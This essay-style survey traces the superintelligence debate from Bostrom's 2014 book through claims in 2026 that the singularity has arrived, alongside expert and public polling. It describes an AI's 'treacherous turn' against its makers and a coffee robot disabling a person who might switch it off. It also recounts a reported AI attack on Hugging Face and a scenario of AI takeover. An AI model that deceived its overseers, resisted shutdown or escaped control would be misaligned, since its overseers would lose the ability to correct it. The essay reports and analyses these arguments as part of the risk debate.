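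Swoboda and colleagues reply that frightening people would be a risky strategy, because voters and politicians are likely to respond by demanding more regulation. A company might accept that risk if it expected rules that it could afford and its smaller rivals could not. Gebru is also suspicious of Elon Musk, who signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause and then announced his own AI company. But his actions fit several explanations, including a sincere fear of what his rivals would build.

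Internal documents that planned the warnings as publicity would be strong evidence of marketing. It would also be strong evidence if a company warned the public of extinction but took no expensive precautions and quietly lobbied against any rule that applied to itself. Expensive precautions are evidence against the marketing explanation, since a company is unlikely to accept pauses as expensive as OpenAI's just to sound impressive. But OpenAI paused because of security failures, so the pauses are better evidence that it feared another break-in than that it feared superintelligence.

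## The two critiques in the debate over superintelligence since 2014

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument about the singularity to a wide audience. Its admirers and critics have since debated feasibility and desirability at the same time, often responding to questions the other side had not raised.

### Bostrom's book and its critics, 2014–2019

Bostrom opened *Superintelligence* with a fable about sparrows who decide that an owl could help them build nests and watch for the cat. One sparrow, Scronkfinkle, suggests learning to tame owls before bringing one home. The others think finding an owl's egg will be hard enough, and most of the flock flies off to look for one.

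The rest of the book makes the same case about machines. Bostrom described several routes to superintelligence, including machine learning, copying human brains into computers and enhancing people biologically. He thought at least one would probably succeed but did not commit to a date. He argued that the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. If its goals were bad, it might cooperate while weak and turn on its makers once strong, which he called a "treacherous turn". He concluded that catastrophe was the default outcome and that people should learn to control such a machine before anyone built it, but he did not ask for a ban. His critique is about desirability, and it matters only if superintelligence is feasible.

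Some critics disputed the timing. In 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Stuart Russell, who defended Bostrom's concern in *Human Compatible* (2019), answered that a better comparison was a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. He also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The example shows that experts who rule out a technology can quickly be proved wrong, but it gives little reason to expect superintelligence soon, since experts have also predicted for decades that fusion power was near.

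Steven Pinker raised objections of both kinds, first in a 2015 essay for the website Edge and then in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). His feasibility critique was that intelligence is a collection of mechanisms for solving particular problems, and that learning about the world takes slow experiments, so no machine could gain unlimited power by thinking alone. He also thought, as Anissimov had, that an engineered machine need not share our evolved urge to dominate, and he argued that a machine clever enough to rewire brains would hardly misunderstand a simple order. These last two arguments are about whether a superintelligence would be dangerous, and they could be right even if someone built one.

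Russell's best-known reply applies the instrumental convergence thesis to a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone will switch it off on the way. The robot succeeds 99 per cent of the time if it leaves that person alone, and always if it disables the person first. A robot that maximizes its chance of success will therefore disable the person if it can, although it has no instinct for survival or power. This answers Pinker's claim about evolution well, but it does not address his claim that experiments are slow, which anticipates Thorstad's later argument about bottlenecks.

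Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, repeated the evolutionary argument in September 2019 in "Don't Fear the Terminator", a *Scientific American* article he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. When Russell raised the coffee robot example in an online discussion, LeCun replied that designers would add safeguards to the robot's goal. In the example above, a penalty for harming people would work if it were worth more than a hundredth of a cup of coffee. But designers would have to anticipate every such harm. Russell had warned that a machine optimizing a few quantities will often push the ones its designers left out to extreme values. LeCun expected engineers to find and correct such faults as they went along.

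LeCun also expected machines to surpass people in every domain eventually. He and Russell therefore agreed on feasibility and addressed the same question, whether engineers could control what they built. Pinker's and Russell's arguments overlapped on only part of that question.

### Letters and a vote in 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It drew over 30,000 signatories, according to *Don’t slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023). The signatories feared propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs, and nonhuman minds that might eventually replace humans. They wanted powerful systems developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and the risks manageable. This critique is conditional, but the proposed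 pause did not match its condition, because six months would pass whether or not anyone had become confident.

The strongest objection came from people the letter had cited in its support. In 2021 the linguist Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their colleagues had written a paper describing a language model as a "stochastic parrot", which strings words together by probability without reference to their meaning. Four of them answered the letter within days. They called its "powerful digital minds" imaginary and wrote that the real dangers came from what companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers, taking other people's data, flooding the public with synthetic media and concentrating power. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and label machine-made content.

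Their statement combined a feasibility critique of superintelligence with a desirability critique of something else, so someone who feared losing control of a superintelligence could accept everything they wrote about workers and data. They also welcomed some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. The two groups disagreed directly about whether powerful digital minds were a real prospect, but the statement was too short to argue the point at length. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* describes the quarrel as the start of a conflict between groups with separate identities, which may explain why agreeing on several policies did little to bring them together.

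Yudkowsky also declined to sign, but for the opposite reason. He wrote in *Time* that a six-month pause was too little and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, published a one-sentence statement calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The statement contains no probability, date or policy, so a person who gives superintelligence a 5 per cent chance this century could sign it, as could someone who expects it in three years and is trying to build it. The signatures show that these people took the danger seriously, but not that they agreed about feasibility or about what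 anyone should do.

The investor Marc Andreessen drew the opposite conclusion a week later in his essay "Why AI Will Save the World". He argued that AI is a set of computer programs that people own and control, and that it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He wanted companies to build it as fast as they could. His argument does not refute the coffee robot example, because a program can do harm in pursuit of its goal without being alive.

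The Munk Debate in Toronto on 22 June was on the motion that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for the motion, against LeCun and Melanie Mitchell. LeCun accepted that machines would become more intelligent than people but thought engineers could keep them obedient, much as they had learned to make jet engines safe. Mitchell thought such machines were a distant prospect and the catastrophe scenarios were speculation.

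These two reasons for rejecting the motion support each other less than they seem to. Mitchell's claim that superhuman machines were distant offered little reassurance if LeCun was right that they were coming, and if her claim was true, nobody yet needed LeCun's safeguards. The speakers could oppose the motion together because it combined the questions of whether such machines were possible, whether they would be dangerous and whether people could control them, and the two did not have to agree on any of these.

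Support for the motion fell from 67 per cent of the audience before the debate to 64 per cent afterwards. The organisers award victory to the side that gains votes, so LeCun and Mitchell won even though most of the audience still disagreed with them. A three-point shift among people who had bought tickets is very weak evidence about the quality of the arguments. The vote also does not show whether those who changed their minds had become less worried about control or less convinced that the machines would arrive.

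### Prohibition or resilience in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Engineers grow an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well. They do not understand the result well enough to choose what it wants.
2. Training for one thing can produce a desire for another. Evolution favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and we now enjoy artificial sweeteners that contain almost no energy.
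3. A superintelligence made in this way would therefore want strange things, and few of them would require keeping people alive.
4. It would defeat us, even if we cannot foresee how. A novice cannot predict a grandmaster's moves but can predict who will win.
5. Nobody would survive the first failure to learn from it.

The second step shows that desires can miss their target, but not that they usually miss it by much, since most people still eat nourishing food and care for their children. The fourth step requires a machine with the practical means to win as well as the intelligence. The book's argument does not depend on the machine feeling any hostility.

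Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to machines built with anything like current techniques and understanding, although the title sounds unconditional. Their objection is therefore conditional, but they think nobody is close to meeting the condition. They want an international ban, and suggest that nobody should own more computing power than the equivalent of eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. They would also outlaw research into more efficient methods, which could make the limit ineffective by reducing the computing power needed.

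In October the Future of Life Institute published the Superintelligence Statement, whose signatories ranged from Hinton, Bengio and Russell to political figures as far apart as Susan Rice and Steve Bannon. They called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which would last until there was both

1. a broad consensus among scientists that developers would build it safely and keep it under control, and
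2. "strong public buy-in".

The prohibition is a conditional desirability critique, and its second condition requires consent. The first condition answers the fear of losing control, and the second answers Häggström's complaint that a few companies are gambling with everyone's lives. Unlike the six-month pause proposed in 2023, the prohibition has no end date, so its supporters do not have to argue for renewing it.

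Both conditions are vague. The signatories did not say whether consensus means 70 per cent of scientists or 95, or whether a majority in China could outvote a minority in India. Critics also asked how scientists could agree that a machine was safe before anyone had built it. Scientists could partly answer this by testing safety methods on weaker systems and checking whether the methods keep working as the systems improve. Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that nobody can test in advance the last step, to a machine able to overpower its makers.

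The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had set out a very different view in April. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" argues that AI will change society over decades, much as electricity did. Researchers invent a method, then companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and organisations rebuild their work around them. Factory owners who bought electric motors, for example, gained little until they redesigned their buildings and production lines, which took about forty years. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that intelligence is the right thing to worry about. They argued that power, meaning the ability to change the world, is what matters, and that people can limit how much of it they give to a machine, however intelligent it is.

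Narayanan and Kapoor made a feasibility critique of rapid transformation and paired it with a policy they called resilience. They argued that society should prepare to absorb and recover from failures, for example by strengthening defences against hacking, auditing AI systems and limiting what those systems can do without a person's approval. They opposed restricting advanced AI to a few trusted developers because they thought such restrictions would be hard to enforce and would concentrate power in a handful of companies, so that one flaw could affect everyone at once.

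The essay and the book both address whether people can learn from mistakes. Resilience works if failures come one at a time and do limited damage, but not if people cannot recover from the first serious one. The pace of progress therefore matters a great deal. If AI doubles its abilities every four months, on some suitable measure, a government that needs three years to write and enforce a rule will face a system 512 times as capable by the time it finishes. If doubling takes four years, the system's abilities will not yet have doubled. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a hospital or a bank decides when to use a system, whatever its score on a test. This answer is good for systems that have effects only once customers adopt them, but weaker for a system that acts inside the laboratory developing it.

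"AI 2027", also published in April 2025, presented an extreme version of the rapid view. In this scenario, by Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and their co-authors, AI systems take over AI research and, in one of two endings, kill nearly everyone in 2030. In November, several of these writers joined Narayanan and Kapoor in publishing a list of points on which they agreed. AI would remain a normal technology until somebody built a much stronger form, and if that form arrived soon, it would not be normal. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved and that a secret intelligence explosion would be bad. They still disagreed largely about how soon the stronger systems would come and how quickly they would matter.

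### The claims of 2026 that it has begun

By the summer of 2026, several heads of AI companies were speaking of the singularity in the present tense. Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, as *AI singularity explained* (Shivam) records. Sam Altman said "We are now, like, in the singularity" in a podcast interview released on the weekend of 25 July. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that he expected it to be "hugely positive". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had been more careful in May, saying that humanity was "in the foothills". On 17 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told economists and bankers at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok that "the singularity is here", in a lecture he published as *Import AI 477* (2026).

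Those who claimed the singularity had arrived did not all mean the same thing. Altman's June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", described a gradual change that people would get used to as it happened. In it, he distinguished a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement from a system that rewrites its own code without help. Fortune (2025) placed him among those who expect a slow, or at least slowish, takeoff, the point when AI begins to improve itself. Musk's evidence, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*, was that AI systems had hacked outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics.

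Clark gave the clearest definition, a period in which AI speeds up scientific and technical progress so much that people find it hard to keep up. He acknowledged that research had been getting less productive for half a century, the trend Thorstad relies on, but argued that AI can now supply much of the missing labour. His examples included mathematical problems for which AI had provided core insights, viruses researchers had designed with AI, and laboratory equipment AI could operate remotely.

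These examples support the claim that AI contributes to research at the frontier. They are weaker evidence that science as a whole has accelerated, because a field can produce several spectacular results without speeding up much overall. Clark also quoted Vinge, whose singularity begins when "greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". A tool that speeds up human scientists could meet Clark's definition without meeting Vinge's. Clark described himself as both a narrator of AI's progress and one of the people responsible for it.

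Russell doubted that even Altman believed the claim. According to Shivam, Russell pointed out that Altman had recently spoken of AI doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. Someone in the middle of an intelligence explosion would hardly expect that to take another twenty months. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objected that rapid progress is not itself the singularity. Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems cannot keep learning after training. The University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) gives much the same reason, that AI cannot yet learn "on the run" or make itself smarter. None of these people thinks superintelligence is impossible, and Russell, Yampolskiy and Bostrom have spent years warning about it.

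James Barrat took Altman's side. He thought the attack on Hugging Face in July showed that AI had already slipped from human control. Brian Jackson, a technology analyst, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a real singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself. He said this had not happened, since the models were pursuing a task people had given them. But this is a poor test of Good's explosion, because a machine could design a long series of better machines on someone's instructions, without choosing a goal of its own.

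In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and one of the best-known critics of the AI industry, complained that none of the executives had defined "singularity", and then tried several definitions. He argued that AI had not escaped human control, because people could still switch it off. The merger of humans and machines that Kurzweil predicted had not happened, and people could still see some way into the future. On Good's definition, Marcus called the claim that the singularity had arrived "laughable", because a machine that surpasses every human at everything must be better than AGI, and current systems were not even AGI.

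As evidence, Marcus offered ten tasks from a bet he had made eighteen months earlier, including writing a prize-worthy book and making a Nobel-calibre discovery with little or no human help. By his count, AI could do no more than two. The tasks are a useful check on the claim that AI can do everything, but they become outdated quickly. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) reports that in November a mathematician at Anthropic working with Claude found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that others have since verified it. Because a mathematician was involved, the proof may not meet Marcus's condition of little or no human help, but it brings AI closer to meeting it.

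His argument about control also has a weakness, because people can switch off a machine only if they know it is misbehaving. Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, reports that OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. Marcus's stronger point is that OpenAI had started the test itself and switched off its usual safeguards. The incident showed that a powerful system was poorly controlled, but not that it was uncontrollable.

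Altman, Clark and Marcus could all be right by their own definitions. Progress may be accelerating, as Clark claims, while no machine matches the best humans at everything, as Marcus claims. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in March that AGI had effectively arrived, yet The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* reports that he later dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". He can consistently believe both if AGI means a machine at the human level, since such a machine need not set off an intelligence explosion.

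Part of the disagreement is factual. It would remain if everyone stopped using the word, and events will settle it. Marcus thinks superintelligence will most likely not arrive this decade, while many people at the leading companies expect it sooner.

### From possibility to pace

Williams, a philosopher, thinks the best sceptics now mostly dispute the predicted speed of change. He divides the case for expecting superintelligence soon into three claims: AI will automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will quickly transform the world. Each claim combines a direction of change with a speed. He is sympathetic to the sceptics but argues that their strongest arguments show at most that the predicted speed and scale are wrong.

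Williams's evidence partly follows from his definition of a "responsible" sceptic. He considers only sceptics who meet that definition, which requires, among other things, accepting that machines could in principle replicate human abilities. This excludes anyone who claims that human-level AI is impossible. Critics who have changed their emphasis, such as Pinker, are better evidence.

In September 2026 Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate with money at stake. Pinker declined, and wrote in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) that the dangers of AI are real but that predictions of doom may be counterproductive. A Chinese news summary of the letter, IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, reports that Pinker conceded he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release them so recklessly. He took bioterrorism, cyberattacks and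 poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wanted careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

Pinker stood by his feasibility critique. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, quotes him as saying that every intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point the series will pass human intelligence. He added that Pinker had doubted further progress at one stage after another since 2019.

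Alexander's reply does not fully support his case, because a series can rise for a long time and then level off, and a machine that passes us may do so only by a little. But repeated underestimates are a fair reason to trust a sceptic's next forecast less. Pinker's point about experiments suggests that even a brilliant machine would have to wait for results. This is an argument about pace and does not rule out superintelligence.

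In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), published on 23 November, Pinker observed that 2027, the year "AI 2027" had called most likely, was about six weeks away, though he acknowledged that its median estimates were somewhat later. A quiet 2027 would discredit the date, but the underlying argument could survive, as with Good's and Yudkowsky's failed forecasts. Robbins (2026), in *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*, a commentary in Rand's voice, notes that Pinker and Alexander agree that the machine is dangerous and that governments should regulate it but not ban it. On this reading, they disagree mainly about what the machine is.

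New evidence has also made rapid progress harder to dismiss. Williams cites a METR assessment that found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving on benchmarks nearly twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI itself. Such a speedup is still far from an explosion, but critics of the amplification premise had doubted this kind of feedback.

Some critics still question feasibility. Communications of the ACM's *Three AI Futures* questions whether intelligence is computable, because nobody knows how to represent common sense or practical skill in a form that a computer can process. It therefore considers Kurzweil's singularity unlikely. But it warns of an "automation singularity", in which companies and governments hand over so many decisions to uncaring machines that people end up subject to them. This would not require superintelligence, and automated customer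 service lines are already an early version of it.

Others question who gets treated as an expert. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that journalists accepted his authority because he had helped to build the technology. It quotes Bender's objection to "how expertise is being constructed" in the news, where industry insiders get a respectful hearing while their critics appear briefly as sceptics. The complaint is fair, since knowing how to train a model does not make someone an expert on extinction, but it gives no reason to think that Coxon was wrong. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, addressed the claim itself, rejecting extinction by 2030 while insisting that AI already does harm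 and carries many real risks.

While feasibility critics have turned to pace, some desirability critics have turned to what would happen if alignment succeeded. Late in 2026, people began debating "handoverism", the idea of giving the future over to AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposes it, writes in *AI #197* that there would be strong pressure to hand over power even to a superintelligence that did what its makers wanted, and that the known alternatives look worse. He thinks it makes no sense to keep building superintelligence without a good plan for what to do if alignment works. Safety research cannot answer this objection, because the objection already assumes that alignment has succeeded. The critique is still conditional, since a convincing plan for sharing the world with such machines would answer it.

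### What each position recommends

A view on feasibility does not settle policy. Marcus doubts that superintelligence will come this decade but wants far more work on safety in case it does. Andreessen, Gebru and Bender all dismissed the idea of a dangerous machine, but Andreessen wanted to speed up AI development, while Gebru and Bender wanted stricter rules. Alexander favours both safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down, according to the IT之家 summary. Shivam reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at the leading companies asked governments to prepare ways to slow frontier AI, though not necessarily to use them. That request makes sense for anyone unsure whether the sceptics are right about pace.

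None of the main participants since 2014 has argued for permanent prohibition on the grounds that even obedient machines would be bad. Permanent prohibition fits McKibben's older objection best. The table lists each policy's clearest supporters and the beliefs behind their support.

| Policy | Supporters | On feasibility | On desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regulation and resilience | Narayanan and Kapoor, Pinker, Gebru and Bender | Superintelligence is distant, gradual or a confused idea | Real systems do harm that laws and good engineering can reduce |
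| Safety research | Bostrom in 2014, Russell, Marcus | Superintelligence is possible, at an uncertain date | It would be dangerous unless people learn to control it |
| Conditional prohibition | Yudkowsky and Soares, signatories of the Superintelligence Statement | Superintelligence is possible and may come soon | Nobody should build it until it is safe, and for the signatories until the public agrees |
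| Permanent prohibition | McKibben, by implication | Superintelligence is possible | It would empty human life of meaning even if it obeyed us |
| Acceleration | Andreessen | AI will become very powerful but remain a tool | The benefits are enormous, and delay costs lives |

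## What experts and the public believe on each question

Researchers have surveyed AI specialists about superintelligence for more than a decade, and pollsters have asked ordinary Americans about it since at least 2023. They have rarely asked the same people both whether it will happen and whether it would be good.

### Will it happen?

In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences about an argument much like Good's. According to this argument, once AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and within five years this could make progress more than ten times as fast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) reports that 12 per cent thought the argument "quite likely" to be broadly correct, 17 per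 cent "likely", 21 per cent "about even", 24 per cent "unlikely" and 26 per cent "quite unlikely".

Half of them leaned against the argument, and 29 per cent leaned towards it. But the claim they were judging was conditional, so someone who thought AI would never do most research could still consider the argument correct. The figures therefore measure belief in runaway progress, not in the singularity as a whole.

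AI Impacts, the research project behind the survey, asked the question again in 2022 and 2023, and the median answer stayed between 41 and 60 per cent each time (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). In 2023 AI Impacts also asked respondents to suppose that machines could already do every task better than people. The median respondent saw a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years later, and a 60 per cent chance that it would be within thirty years. These researchers doubted an explosion as fast as Bostrom's, which takes months at most, but thought one that took decades, as Chalmers allowed, was more likely than not.

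AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 researchers, about a tenth replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed people invited by mistake. It thinks the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences it draws on.

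The respondents estimated when there would be a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The full definition, in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, comes with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so respondents were supposed to ignore how long employers would take to use the machines. Their combined answer was 2042, compared with 2061 in 2016. Müller and Bostrom (2016) remark in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* that forecasters tend to say "in 25 years or so" whenever they are asked. That habit can't explain these answers, because the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18.

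When AI Impacts asked for the year by which machines could fully automate every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Such machines could presumably do every job, so the gap is hard to explain by any difference in the technology. AI Impacts does not know what causes it. Until the cause is known, neither date alone is a reliable basis for a forecast.

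The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the results in June. The panel includes experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gives an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

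The 2050 date is conditional, so an expert who held both median views would give AGI only a 40 per cent chance of arriving by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5). The institute also asked how much AI will matter by 2040, which is closer to the question of the singularity. On average, experts gave an 11 per cent chance that it would matter as much as the rise of humans, and superforecasters gave 8.5 per cent.

The news site Cybernews got much bolder answers from 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, as Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports. Two-thirds thought AGI already existed or would arrive within five years. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, and this lower bar probably explains much of the difference. Only 6 per cent thought superintelligence already existed,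 though 26 per cent believed AI could already improve itself recursively.

Only 4 per cent of the Cybernews respondents said nobody could ever build AGI, and 3 per cent said AI would never improve itself recursively. The sample is small, but it suggests that few researchers now hold the strongest feasibility critiques. A weaker critique remains popular, as more than half said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. So at least 18 per cent of the sample must have thought AGI both needed a breakthrough and was no more than five years away.

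### Would it be good?

Researchers can measure opinion on desirability alone by telling people to assume that the machines will exist. Müller and Bostrom did this in 2012 and 2013, and their respondents put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result for humanity at about one in three. When AI Impacts asked a similar question in 2023, about 68 per cent of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

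Newspapers more often quote a question that makes no such assumption. AI Impacts asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in December 2024, when the mean was 18 per cent. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents said 1 per cent or less and a quarter said 25 per cent or more.

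This question combines feasibility with desirability. One researcher might answer 10 per cent because she is sure superintelligence will come and gives it a 10 per cent chance of ending in disaster. Another might give the same answer because he thinks superintelligence has only a 20 per cent chance of arriving, but a 50 per cent chance of ending in disaster if it does. Proof that engineers could control the machines would reassure them both, but only the second doubts feasibility. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the rise between 2023 and 2024 whether researchers had come to think the machines more dangerous or only more likely. The expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved five years closer over the same period, which could account for some of the rise.

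Critics also complain that the way AI Impacts frames its questions about extinction promotes the idea of an existential threat, as Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports. Portfolio describes evidence from a separate study that prompting matters. More than 4,000 AI researchers could name any concern, and only 3 per cent put existential risk first. This is compatible with AI Impacts' results, since someone can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about something that is happening now. When AI Impacts' respondents rated various scenarios, 83 per cent had substantial or extreme concern about AI spreading false information, compared with 46 per cent for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

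The choice of sample can matter even more than the wording. Organisers of an event on AI risk at Harvard University asked their audience nearly the same extinction question. The mean answer before the event was 50.5 per cent, compared with 16.2 per cent among AI researchers in 2023, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). People who choose to attend such an event are not typical. Surveys of experts with a reply rate of 10 per cent could also have unrepresentative samples. The bias could run in either direction, because *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

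AI researchers are also divided about how fast AI should develop. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked them what pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four per cent chose faster, 34 per cent slower and 29 per cent the current pace. Wanting slower development is weak evidence that someone expects AI to turn out badly. In the Cybernews survey, nearly 40 per cent wanted to slow down the most advanced systems, but only 29 per cent expected AI to be bad for humanity in the long run, and 48.5 per cent expected it to be good.

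### What the public wants

Americans have said in several polls that they do not want superintelligence, at least for now. In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 people for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. According to Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?*, 63 per cent of voters said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence.

The Future of Life Institute commissioned a poll of 2,000 adults, carried out between 29 September and 5 October 2025, and released it alongside its Superintelligence Statement. The institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64 per cent wanted nobody to develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable. *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, an article in Transformer, whose publisher receives money from the institute,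 divides that figure into 30 per cent who said nobody should ever develop it and 34 per cent who would allow it once people had confirmed that it could be made safe.

The second group holds a conditional desirability critique. The first group's critique sounds unconditional, but its members may have had different reasons for saying "never". Some may share McKibben's fear for the meaning of life, and others may think that no one will ever be able to control such a machine. Permanent prohibition has far more support among the public than among the writers who have led the debate since 2014.

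Only 5 per cent of respondents supported the current course of fast, unregulated development. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, restated this as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That doesn't follow, because a person could want America to win the race and still want the government to regulate it, and some respondents may have had no opinion.

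In September 2026 the polling firm Data for Progress asked more than 1,300 likely voters about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI until a new regulator was in place and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports 68 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against, with majorities in both parties supporting the bill. But voters had to accept or reject the pause and the ban together, so the poll doesn't measure support for the ban alone. The bill also defines superintelligence as AI that can surpass human cognition and resist attempts to shut it down, so the result doesn't show how many voters would oppose superintelligence even if it obeyed people.

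News organisations commissioned several polls that autumn, after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slower pace, mostly about AI in general. Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September and found that 48 per cent wanted to pause development and 31 per cent wanted to continue (The Blaze, *Poll: Most think AI could do this to humanity*, 2026). A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, found that 55 per cent thought slowing down would be good and 13 per cent thought it would be bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*). In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, 64 per cent said AI was developing too fast (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

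CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 adults YouGov polled from 16 to 18 September want to stop AI completely. This need not contradict the 30 per cent who would never allow superhuman AI, because the two polls asked about different things, and a person can want to keep her chatbot without wanting anyone to build a superintelligence. Most of the CBS respondents also thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. The United States could do that while slowing down only if China moved slowly enough to stay behind.

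Pollsters have also asked Americans whether they expect a catastrophe, and the results depend on which answers are counted. In the Politico poll, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, made up of 26 per cent who chose "moderate" and 37 per cent who called the risk significant or destruction almost certain. A few weeks later, 33 per cent told ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that there was a "high risk" of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. That is close to Politico's figure of 37 per cent, which leaves out the "moderate" answers.

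Pollsters rarely ask the public about feasibility alone. Yahoo News and YouGov came close in October 2025, when they asked 1,770 adults whether AI was likely to become so advanced that humans could no longer control it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63 per cent thought so and that 53 per cent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. So at least one American in ten expected people to lose control of AI but did not think it likely to destroy them. Most experts who dispute the control argument would not go so far as to expect a loss of control.

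### Do the two beliefs go together?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics, on both the feasibility and the desirability of AGI. He defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, which is closer to what Chalmers calls AI+ than to what Chalmers calls AI. Only 27 per cent agreed that existing methods could produce it. Field also asked when people should build it, with answers ranging from never to as fast as possible.

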